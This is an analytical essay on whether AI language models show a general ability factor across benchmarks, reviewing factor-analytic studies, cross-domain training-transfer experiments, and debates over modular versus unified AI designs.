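Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, 591 models from the public repository Hugging Face, with scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They had expected the scores to fit the hierarchy of CHC theory, with a general factor above four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That structure produced negative variances, which are impossible, for two of the four abilities. The version that fitted acceptably had a general factor and one smaller factor shared by the reading and knowledge tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

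Test scores correlate more strongly in AI models than in people partly because the models' scores are more reliable. Psychologists keep tests short because people get tired, and short tests are less reliable. The typical test in Ilić and Gignac's study had 300 questions. Measurement error weakens correlations, and the models' scores contain very little of it. On the six shortest tests, with about 50 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery, because none measured spatial ability.

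Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. Correlations between test scores can't settle the question. If some students had memorised more of a textbook than others, their scores on all its chapters would correlate, however well they could reason.

Others have since analysed newer models and different benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from a public leaderboard. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analysed WILD, a dataset of benchmark results. Greg Burnham described a similar analysis for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Krakauer compared major releases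 from several companies.

| Analysis | Data | Variance held by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | almost 70% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
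| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because some come from factor analysis and others from principal component analysis, which also counts the part of each score specific to one test. For 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component would hold at least:

(1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12 ≈ 75%

So the choice of method alone could have raised Ilić and Gignac's 66% by nine points.

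A strong general factor can coexist with clusters of related abilities, as it does in people. If models had largely separate faculties for mathematics and programming, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate much more strongly than a mathematics benchmark and a programming one. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they ranked the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. The clusters exist, but a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category nearly as well as on one from the same category.

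### How many other factors there are

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that explains more variance than a single test. Horn's parallel analysis is usually stricter, because it keeps only components larger than those in random data with the same number of models and tests. By Horn's method, the WILD dataset has up to three components, and Haznitrama and colleagues' data have one.

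Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they gave names such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Two question-answering benchmarks fell under different factors, because one requires graduate-level physics and the other mostly requires finding evidence in a text. Two models with almost the same rating from human judges had quite different strengths.

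However, Maimon and colleagues counted factors by Kaiser's rule and required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. In random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks, the largest component would typically account for more variance than three tasks combined, so Kaiser's rule would accept it. They also assumed that the eight skills were uncorrelated. Thurstone's factors excluded *g* until psychologists allowed them to correlate, and the same may be true of these eight skills. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number, and the factors may still be useful for choosing a model for a particular job.

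### Tests outside the usual batteries

A factor analysis can describe only the abilities its tests measure. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. In Raven's matrices, the model has to complete a pattern of shapes or symbols. In a test of spatial working memory, it opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes it should know are empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes.

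A model's combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to tasks that look very different from exam questions. But scores on the matrices presented as pictures correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Across six models, they correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's second set of grid puzzles.

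Visual reasoning may therefore be a partly separate faculty in these models. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a version of the box search that used only pictures, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information. People, by contrast, solved about 81% of the matrices when they were shown as pictures and 43% to 44% when they were given as text. With only ten models, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a moderately strong link to the general factor remains possible.

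### "Claudiness"

Burnham looked for variation in Epoch AI's benchmark scores that the general component did not explain. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so he estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The general component had broadly similar positive weights for different benchmarks, such as 0.30 for a set of hard science questions and 0.23 for a test of fixing software. Only one other component came close to being larger than chance would produce.

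That second component gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights to those that involve video, visual physics or very hard mathematics. Burnham first interpreted it as being good at carrying out tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague immediately identified the pattern as Claude's, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

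Without the list of models, a reader could easily have taken this component for a faculty of practical action. It may instead reflect Anthropic's choice to concentrate on software agents. A factor in human scores can reflect schooling in a similar way, but no single school has taught five of the highest scorers in a sample.

### Krakauer's rise and fall of *G*

Krakauer examined whether the general factor changes as developers find new ways to build models. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. The five benchmarks in his main analysis covered academic knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short computer programs (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond). Only 19 models had scores on all five. The first component,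 which he calls *G*, accounted for 90% of the variance.

Some of the correlation between benchmarks must come from progress over time. If newer models are better at everything, any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that mixes old and new models. MMLU scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year and MATH scores by about 34, and release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark.

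Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. If the line predicts 60% for a model released in June 2024 and the model scores 70%, it counts as 10 points above expectation. The first component of these distances still accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.71. A model that scores above expectation for its date on one benchmark usually does so on the others. This is the best evidence in his paper that the general factor reflects more than models improving over time.

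Krakauer then compared two periods, with seven models in each. *G* accounted for 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise, for example in programming or step-by-step reasoning. In his account, they had all previously trained larger models on more text, so the models improved at everything together.

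His explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. If the five benchmarks all correlate equally, 92% corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 and 77% to one of 0.71. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.99 for a single correlation of 0.90 and about −0.09 to 0.95 for one of 0.71. Averaging over ten pairs of benchmarks reduces the uncertainty only slightly, because all ten correlations come from the same seven models. A separate test on four benchmarks found a significant change in early 2024, but Krakauer warns that the test can't distinguish a change in structure from a trend over time.

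The periods differ in other ways. Krakauer rules out the time trend as the cause of the fall because there is almost none within six months, but by his own dates the earlier period lasted about a year. It included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, and GPT-4, which was more than halfway up his scale from weakest to strongest. By the later period, the average score had risen from 59% to 80%, which left models less room to differ. A narrower range of ability weakens correlations, as Spearman argued about the Columbia students.

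For models released after September 2024, *G* accounted for only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging that separated models that reason at length from those that mainly recall what they learned in training. He had only four such models, too few to test the idea.

### A test that could not find a second factor

No second component passed Krakauer's parallel analysis in any sample where he could run it. This is not strong evidence for a single ability, as some arithmetic that isn't in his paper shows. Five standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 5. In the sample of 19 models, *G* accounted for 4.50, which left 0.50 for the other four components together. The second component needed more than 1.48 to pass, so it would have failed even if it had accounted for all of the remaining variance.

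The same is true of every sample he tested except one, which had six benchmarks and nine models. In that sample, the second component had a value of 1.49, below the threshold of 1.92. These results therefore can't rule out smaller, real factors beneath *G*.

### Whether models trade one ability for another

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting *G* from the scores and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that, once *G* is removed, greater capability in one area comes "at the expense of another". On this reading, models that look like generalists have hidden, competing specialisms.

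Another calculation, also not in his paper, shows that the average had to be close to that figure. *G* is a weighted sum of the five scores, and his weights were almost equal, between 0.44 and 0.46. If they were exactly equal, removing *G* would mean subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. For example, a model with scores of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 has an average of 1, so its remainders are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. The remainders always add to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another.

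Suppose that there are K benchmarks, that the remainders on each have the same variance s², and that their average correlation is r. Because the sum of the remainders is always zero, its variance is zero too:

K·s² + K(K − 1)·r·s² = 0

r = −1/(K − 1)

For five benchmarks, this gives −0.25. The small difference from −0.24 is expected because the real weights and variances are not exactly equal. Five human intelligence tests with nearly equal loadings, or five measurements of people's height with slightly different rulers, would give about the same result. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off.

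The pattern could still be meaningful, because the calculation does not determine which pairs of benchmarks correlate positively and which negatively. The remainders for competition mathematics and hard science correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution. He found part of this pattern in both periods, although the correlation between competition mathematics and hard science fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

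Even if the groups are real, improving in one need not mean getting worse in another. The remainders for school arithmetic and hard science had the most negative correlation, at −0.80. But when Krakauer removed only the time trend, the correlation between the two benchmarks was +0.47. A model that was unusually good at school arithmetic for its date was usually good at hard science too. If developers could only improve one by making the other worse, that correlation should have been negative.

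### Whether the factor is just model size

Model size, like release date, could raise many scores at once. Larger models, which have more adjustable weights, tend to do better on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its general ability, with the steepest gains up to about 10 billion weights.

Kearns argued that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size explained almost half of the differences between models on that factor.

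His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets size influence each ability directly, and it transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit of 100%. Leaving out some constants, the transformation is:

new score = log[(score − score from guessing) / (1 − score)]

On questions with two options, guessing gives an average score of 50%. A score of 75% then becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.4 and 99% becomes 3.9. The step from 90% to 99% counts for more than the step from 75% to 90%, which makes sense if the last few questions are the hardest.

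Kearns extracted five factors in each analysis. With both changes, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. The larger covered simple tasks such as counting objects, and the smaller covered sarcasm, causal judgement and some logic. A third factor, with 14%, covered problems with many steps, which mostly only the largest models could solve. It resembled the second factor in the ordinary analysis. The remaining two were minor. Kearns concluded that including size showed that the general factor was illusory.

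His own results point to a different cause, since the factors were almost the same when he ran the analysis with transformed scores but without size.

| Analysis | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

The transformation split the factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. When Kearns controlled for size more directly, by subtracting the score predicted from each model's size on each task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlations are about as strong as those among human test scores.

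Splitting the dominant factor also does not get rid of a general factor. Kearns's three largest factors all rise with model size, so they probably correlate with one another, and a second analysis of those correlations might yield a general factor above them, as it did when Eysenck and the Thurstones studied human abilities. Kearns also tested whether five factors from his model predict scores on a new task better than five principal components do. They did on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

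Size and general ability also need not be rival explanations. A larger model may do better at many things because its size gives it a general ability to learn from text. Size would then be a cause of the general factor, just as good childhood nutrition might be a cause of *g*. To show that the factor is merely a stand-in for size, Kearns would need evidence that size improves each skill separately.

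### Shared data and chosen benchmarks

AI models are less independent of one another than people are. Krakauer notes that companies train them on overlapping collections of internet text. Models that have learned more from the same text will do better on everything it covers, even if the topics have nothing else in common. Many models on Hugging Face are also modified copies of a few originals, such as Meta's Llama, and inherit their strengths. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, which left 591. Related models with different names could have remained, so the sample probably contains far fewer than 591 independent cases.

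Benchmarks also differ in the range of release dates of the models they cover. Epoch AI's example is METR's time horizon, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put those two models in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models from December 2024 onwards is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks, because those models are closer in ability.

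Finally, people choose the benchmarks, and companies know which ones their customers read about. If every company works to improve the same dozen scores, those scores will rise together. Adding one benchmark can also change the result. When Krakauer included MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, only nine models had complete scores. The first component's share was then 62%, and programming contributed less than half as much to *G* as the knowledge tests did. Because the sample and the benchmarks changed together, their effects can't be separated.

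### The deep and the contingent explanation

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Companies work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

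Suppose, for example, that skill in law and skill in chemistry each cost $1 million a point. A company that spends $20 million on each gets a model that scores 20 in both, and one that spends $60 million on each gets a model that scores 60. Across many such companies the two scores would correlate perfectly because both depend on the budget, even though learning law does nothing for a model's chemistry. Krakauer's correction for release date can't distinguish between the two worlds, because companies that release models in the same month still have different budgets.

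If a company spends everything on improving its model at chemistry, the model will also get better at law if the correlation between abilities is deep, but not if it is contingent. Experiments that train one skill and measure others can test this, so they are more informative than another factor analysis.

The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on software agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But the spending alone isn't conclusive, because training on such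 data might improve other skills as well.

He proposes testing models on something unusual, with questions that could not have been in their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. They should in the deep world, but there is no reason to expect it in the contingent world, because nobody has paid for that skill. A suitable test is hard to find because companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention than those they do well on, which could make abilities look more separate than they are.

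A test can also be too unusual to help. When ARC-AGI-3 first appeared, every model scored near zero, so the scores varied too little to compare with the general component. The picture matrices come closer to what Burnham has in mind, since models' scores on them varied widely and barely correlated with their scores on the standard benchmarks. But ten models are too few to decide the question, and models that reason well could have scored poorly because they misread the images.

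The answer affects how fast AI can improve and at what cost. In the deep world, progress on a few tasks should carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained to do. In the contingent world, as Burnham puts it, developers must pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. He sees no limit in principle to how many skills they could add this way, but progress would then depend on whether they could keep raising money.

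## Building faculties one by one or training a single system

If intelligence is a collection of separable faculties, engineers can build it in parts. One team can work on memory, another on reasoning and a third on vision, and each can test its part before the teams combine them. The memory team can improve its part without worrying about damaging vision. If a single ability underlies all these faculties, this division wastes effort, and engineers should train one system and improve it as a whole.

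John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, argued in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) that intelligence involves many mechanisms, and that researchers had learned to make computers carry out only some of them. He therefore rejected the idea that intelligence is a single thing whose presence in a machine is a yes-or-no question. McCarthy would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively on a task that needs only well-understood mechanisms. On this view, AI advances as researchers work out the missing mechanisms. McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, had already pointed out that people perform many tasks for which nobody could suggest a clear mechanism.

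The correlations between human test scores are compatible with McCarthy's view. He cites Arthur Jensen's suggestion that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in their biochemistry and physiology. If Jensen is right, tests measure the quantities that vary between people, not the mechanisms they share. Machines can differ in the mechanisms themselves, so abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. For example, a child who can repeat a long series of digits tends to do well on other tests, but even a very limited computer can repeat digits.

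### Minds built from parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky suggested that a mind consists of many simple agents working together, none of which is intelligent by itself. One of his examples explains an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which an adult pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one. Children of about five usually say there is now more water, while children a few years older say the amount is the same.

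In Minsky's account, the younger child has one agent that compares heights and another that compares widths, and the height agent usually determines the answer. The older child has gained a manager that overrides both agents when their results conflict, so that the answer comes from a third agent, which detects that no water was added or removed. She doesn't need better height or width agents. Mental growth therefore depends partly on new ways of managing old abilities, so engineers who built every faculty separately would still have to build the managers. Minsky sketched hundreds of mechanisms but did not turn them into a working mind.

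Other researchers did build working systems, called cognitive architectures. These fix the main parts of a mind and how they connect, and leave the knowledge to be filled in. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began one of them, Soar, in the early 1980s. Soar keeps the current situation in a working memory and rules in a long-term store. Its developers later added separate stores for facts and past experiences. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar treats the difficulty as a new problem. It then saves the solution as a new rule, so it won't get stuck there again. In 1997, Soar programs flew hundreds of missions in a two-day American military simulation, using thousands of rules that people had written about air combat.

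John Anderson's ACT-R has a similar division of labour but aims to explain human thought. It has modules for vision, hand movements, factual memory and the current goal. Each passes one item at a time to a central system, which applies a rule about every 50 milliseconds. If a step in an algebra problem takes six rules and a memory search of 0.4 seconds, ACT-R predicts that a person will need:

6 × 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.7 seconds

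Models of this kind have matched people's speed and errors in many experiments, and the same research led to successful tutoring programs for school algebra. But neither architecture became broadly capable, because people had to write more knowledge by hand for most new tasks.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler applied the collection view to much more advanced AI. He argued that such AI could consist of many services, each with a limited job such as translating a document or checking a design, rather than a single agent. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to cover any task people wanted. Drexler thought this would also be safer, since people can test a service with a limited job and restrict the information it has.

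A system built from separate services is weakest where they connect. If a job passes through five services and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A coordinator has to detect mistakes and decide which service should fix them. For a job as varied as running a company, the coordinator might need to understand nearly everything the services do, which would make it a general system itself.

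### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, later a co-author of *Reward is enough*, gave the best-known argument against designing minds by hand in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In the 1970s, some speech-recognition programs relied on what their designers knew about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical programs with less of this knowledge and much more computation beat them, and neural networks later used even less built-in knowledge and even more computation. Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. He argued that built-in knowledge helps at first but progress then stalls, while methods that can use more computation, namely search and learning, keep improving as computers get cheaper. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

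The history supports Sutton well and counts heavily against hand-written rules like those of the Soar pilots, but it doesn't show that one system should do everything. AlphaZero used a single learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but its developers trained a separate network for each. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson but still argue for specialized systems. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a program that predicts how proteins fold, but think the program will always benefit from concentrating on proteins.

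In 2022, DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to do 604 tasks with one set of weights. The tasks included playing video games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm, and Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Language models have since become far more capable across many tasks. Yet a single network may contain separate abilities, as Han and colleagues found when they disabled neurons in larger models. A better test of whether abilities are separate is whether training in one subject improves performance in another.

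### Training one skill and testing others

In the "deep" world that Burnham described for Epoch AI, but not in his "contingent" one, training a model in one subject should improve its performance in others. In 2025 and 2026 many researchers trained models with public weights on one subject and tested them on others. Most, like DeepSeek's developers with R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers.

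The results at first seem to conflict. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 published models with their versions from before this training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Individual models varied widely. One model trained on programming gained 30 points in that subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points both in programming and elsewhere.

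These models had also been built in different ways, so Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They trained each copy of a small model on 40,000 problems in either mathematics, programming or subjects that require more background knowledge. No copy improved significantly outside the area it was trained on. After mathematics training, accuracy rose by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 elsewhere. When they repeated the mathematics training on a different starting model, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and by 1.4 elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. Their conclusion that the training process itself explains the lack of improvement in other areas is therefore too strong.

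*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found much more transfer. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a reward for each correct answer, and another on open-ended conversation, with rewards from a separate model trained to predict people's preferences.

| Score (%) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
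|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| After mathematics only | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| After conversation only | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Conversation practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. Yin and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors rather than from writing answers in the right format. The second model may have rewarded sound reasoning, though, so the conversation practice may have included some training in reasoning. Mathematics practice still helped more with the hardest problems. On a set of difficult competition papers, the mathematics copy scored 14.3% and the conversation copy 11.7%.

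Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues started with a model that had learned mainly to predict text, so almost any practice could teach it to use what it already knew. The small model in Hu's main experiment had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, which left less for general practice to bring out.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this transfer in both directions by training each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. In the logic problems, the model has to work out which people on an island always tell the truth and which always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

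| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics, but only logic training brought the logic score to 97.7%, while the other copies finished between 26% and 33%. A single ability that improved with any training would not produce such uneven results. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already read a lot of mathematics and little of this kind of logic. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same pattern. Mathematics, programming and science, which are common in training text, improved after training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables barely improved.

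Yang's copies of the model scored 58% to 66% on MATH500 after training, but Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.6% before any training. Part of Yang's gain in mathematics may therefore reflect adjustment to the testing conditions.

The method of training can matter as much as the subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, from 45.7% to 53.2%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's written solutions improved its mathematics nearly as much but lowered that average to 21.1%. Reinforcement learning also raised the average on four tests of reasoning outside mathematics from about 30% to 51%. Much of that rise came from a planning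 test, without which the average rose from 37% to 46%.

Training a model to imitate worked solutions in one subject can either harm or improve its reasoning in others. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained one model on short mathematics solutions mixed with ordinary conversation. Its score on school arithmetic rose from 40.7% to 72.4%, but it got worse on six of eight general reasoning tests. A larger model, which another team had trained on only 817 long solutions that included checks and corrections, improved by 10.2% on hard science questions and 11.8% on logic questions, relative to its earlier scores. Training on long solutions also led it to write longer answers in other subjects. Checking one's work is useful in almost every subject, so the habit can transfer even if mathematical knowledge doesn't.

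Games may teach such habits as well as mathematics does. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 text versions of games and then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated problems. It scored 63.48%, higher than both the untrained model and versions trained on mathematics or programming. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced the collection, practice with games improved models' algebra by 21.8% even though they remained poor at the games, so they evidently gained something other than skill at games.

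Studies disagree about whether mathematics and programming, the two skills that developers train most, improve each other. Hu and colleagues found that training on either one improved the other, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training often made programming worse.

Together, the experiments fit neither of Burnham's worlds. Ways of working, such as reasoning at length and checking the result, seem to transfer widely. The benefits of practice that brings out knowledge a model already has also seem to transfer widely. But skill at an unfamiliar kind of problem mostly needs its own training. However, the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies don't publish comparable experiments on their much larger models.

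Training a network on one skill can also weaken another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they reversed the order, the final science score was 40.8%. Separate science and mathematics systems would avoid this problem, but mixing subjects in training can also prevent it. When they trained a model on mathematics, science and logic problems together, it scored 40.0% in science and did better at logic than a model trained on logic alone.

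### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he argued that people use the term for human intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to them. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than machines because they can't remember enough possible lines of play, though robots still can't do what any cat can.

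Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong conclusion from chess, because it is remarkable that people could invent the game at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

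LeCun also co-authored Goldfeder's paper, which appeared two months later and replied to Hassabis. It argues that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. For example, suppose a machine has 100 switches and a light, and an arbitrary rule decides which settings turn on the light. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so memorising the rule could take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than any brain can hold.

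That settles the point about universal intelligence, which Hassabis had already conceded for finite systems, but it leaves open whether people are general in a useful sense, because nobody needs to learn arbitrary rules for 100 switches. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite, has the same weakness because it gives problems that nobody cares about the same weight as any others.

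Much of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "general", and either man's usage could be a reasonable explication. Both usages concern breadth, so choosing between them would not settle whether faculties are separable. The two men's views of existing systems were also closer than the argument suggests. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said at Davos in January that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

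Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to beat people at any human task and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. Their proposal is close to Chollet's definition but leaves out his comparison to humans. It needs a similar judgement about which tasks matter, because they don't define "useful".

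Goldfeder and colleagues expect many specialists to reach this goal before a single generalist does, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a strong example. Yin's experiment is a weak counterexample, because concentrating on mathematics gave little advantage except on the hardest problems. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a single system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts internally. This exception makes their prediction hard to test, because a successful generalist would probably have such parts.

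### General models with added tools

Companies in 2026 mostly sell a mixture of the two designs. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude join a general model to a search engine, a computer that can run programs, and files that hold notes between conversations. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If a user wants the average rainfall of 50 cities, the model can search for the figures, write a short program to average them, and save the answer for later. The tools resemble Drexler's services, but the coordinator is a single trained network, as Sutton would recommend, rather than a set of hand-written rules.

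The question of whether an added tool counts as a faculty of the system resembles an older one about whether a person's tools can be part of their mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can easily consult it and trusts what he has written there.

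By that standard, notes that a model writes and rereads in every conversation can reasonably be counted as part of its memory, while the case for a search engine that the user can switch off is weaker. A tester also has to ask whether the model, the tool or the tool's designer solved the problem. Anyone can get correct sums from a calculator, but a model that can run programs still has to work out what to calculate. If the tool contains a solution that an engineer wrote for that very problem, the engineer deserves the credit, as Block said of his imaginary conversation machine.

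Creus Castanyer and colleagues show how hard it can be to separate these contributions. They gave three versions of GPT-5.6 the survival game Craftax, in which a player gathers resources and explores nine floors. A basic harness supplied the instructions and the history of the game. A richer one also kept short notes on plans and landmarks and gave advice about the current floor. With the basic harness, one version, Sol, levelled off at about 11% of the maximum reward, however much it reasoned. With the richer one, it reached 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Another version, Luna, averaged higher with the basic harness than with the richer one. These are averages of only five games each, but they suggest that external memory helps only a model that can use it well. Because the richer harness also gave advice, Sol's gain can't be attributed to memory alone.

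The format of the game mattered even more. With the richer harness and a slightly lower reasoning setting, Sol scored 11.4% with the game shown as a grid of symbols, 3.7% with pictures and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. A tester who used only the text version might have concluded that Sol could hardly plan. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 likewise came from different harnesses.

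Whether to include a tool in a test therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing a product should test it with every tool its staff will have, but a researcher testing whether a model can do arithmetic should take away the calculator.

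## Tests that score each faculty

An average score doesn't show which ability a system lacks. A clinic that wants an assistant to follow patients for months needs to know how good the assistant's memory is, however well it does on everything else. Some researchers therefore report a cognitive profile, with a separate score for each faculty. They have to choose which faculties to list, and their lists differ.

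### Ten domains adapted from human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from CHC theory, divided each into narrower abilities, and described tasks that would show whether a system has each ability. They did not compile a fixed dataset, because they wanted testers to use the best tests available at the time. Anyone can do the grading, so two graders may give the same system different scores.

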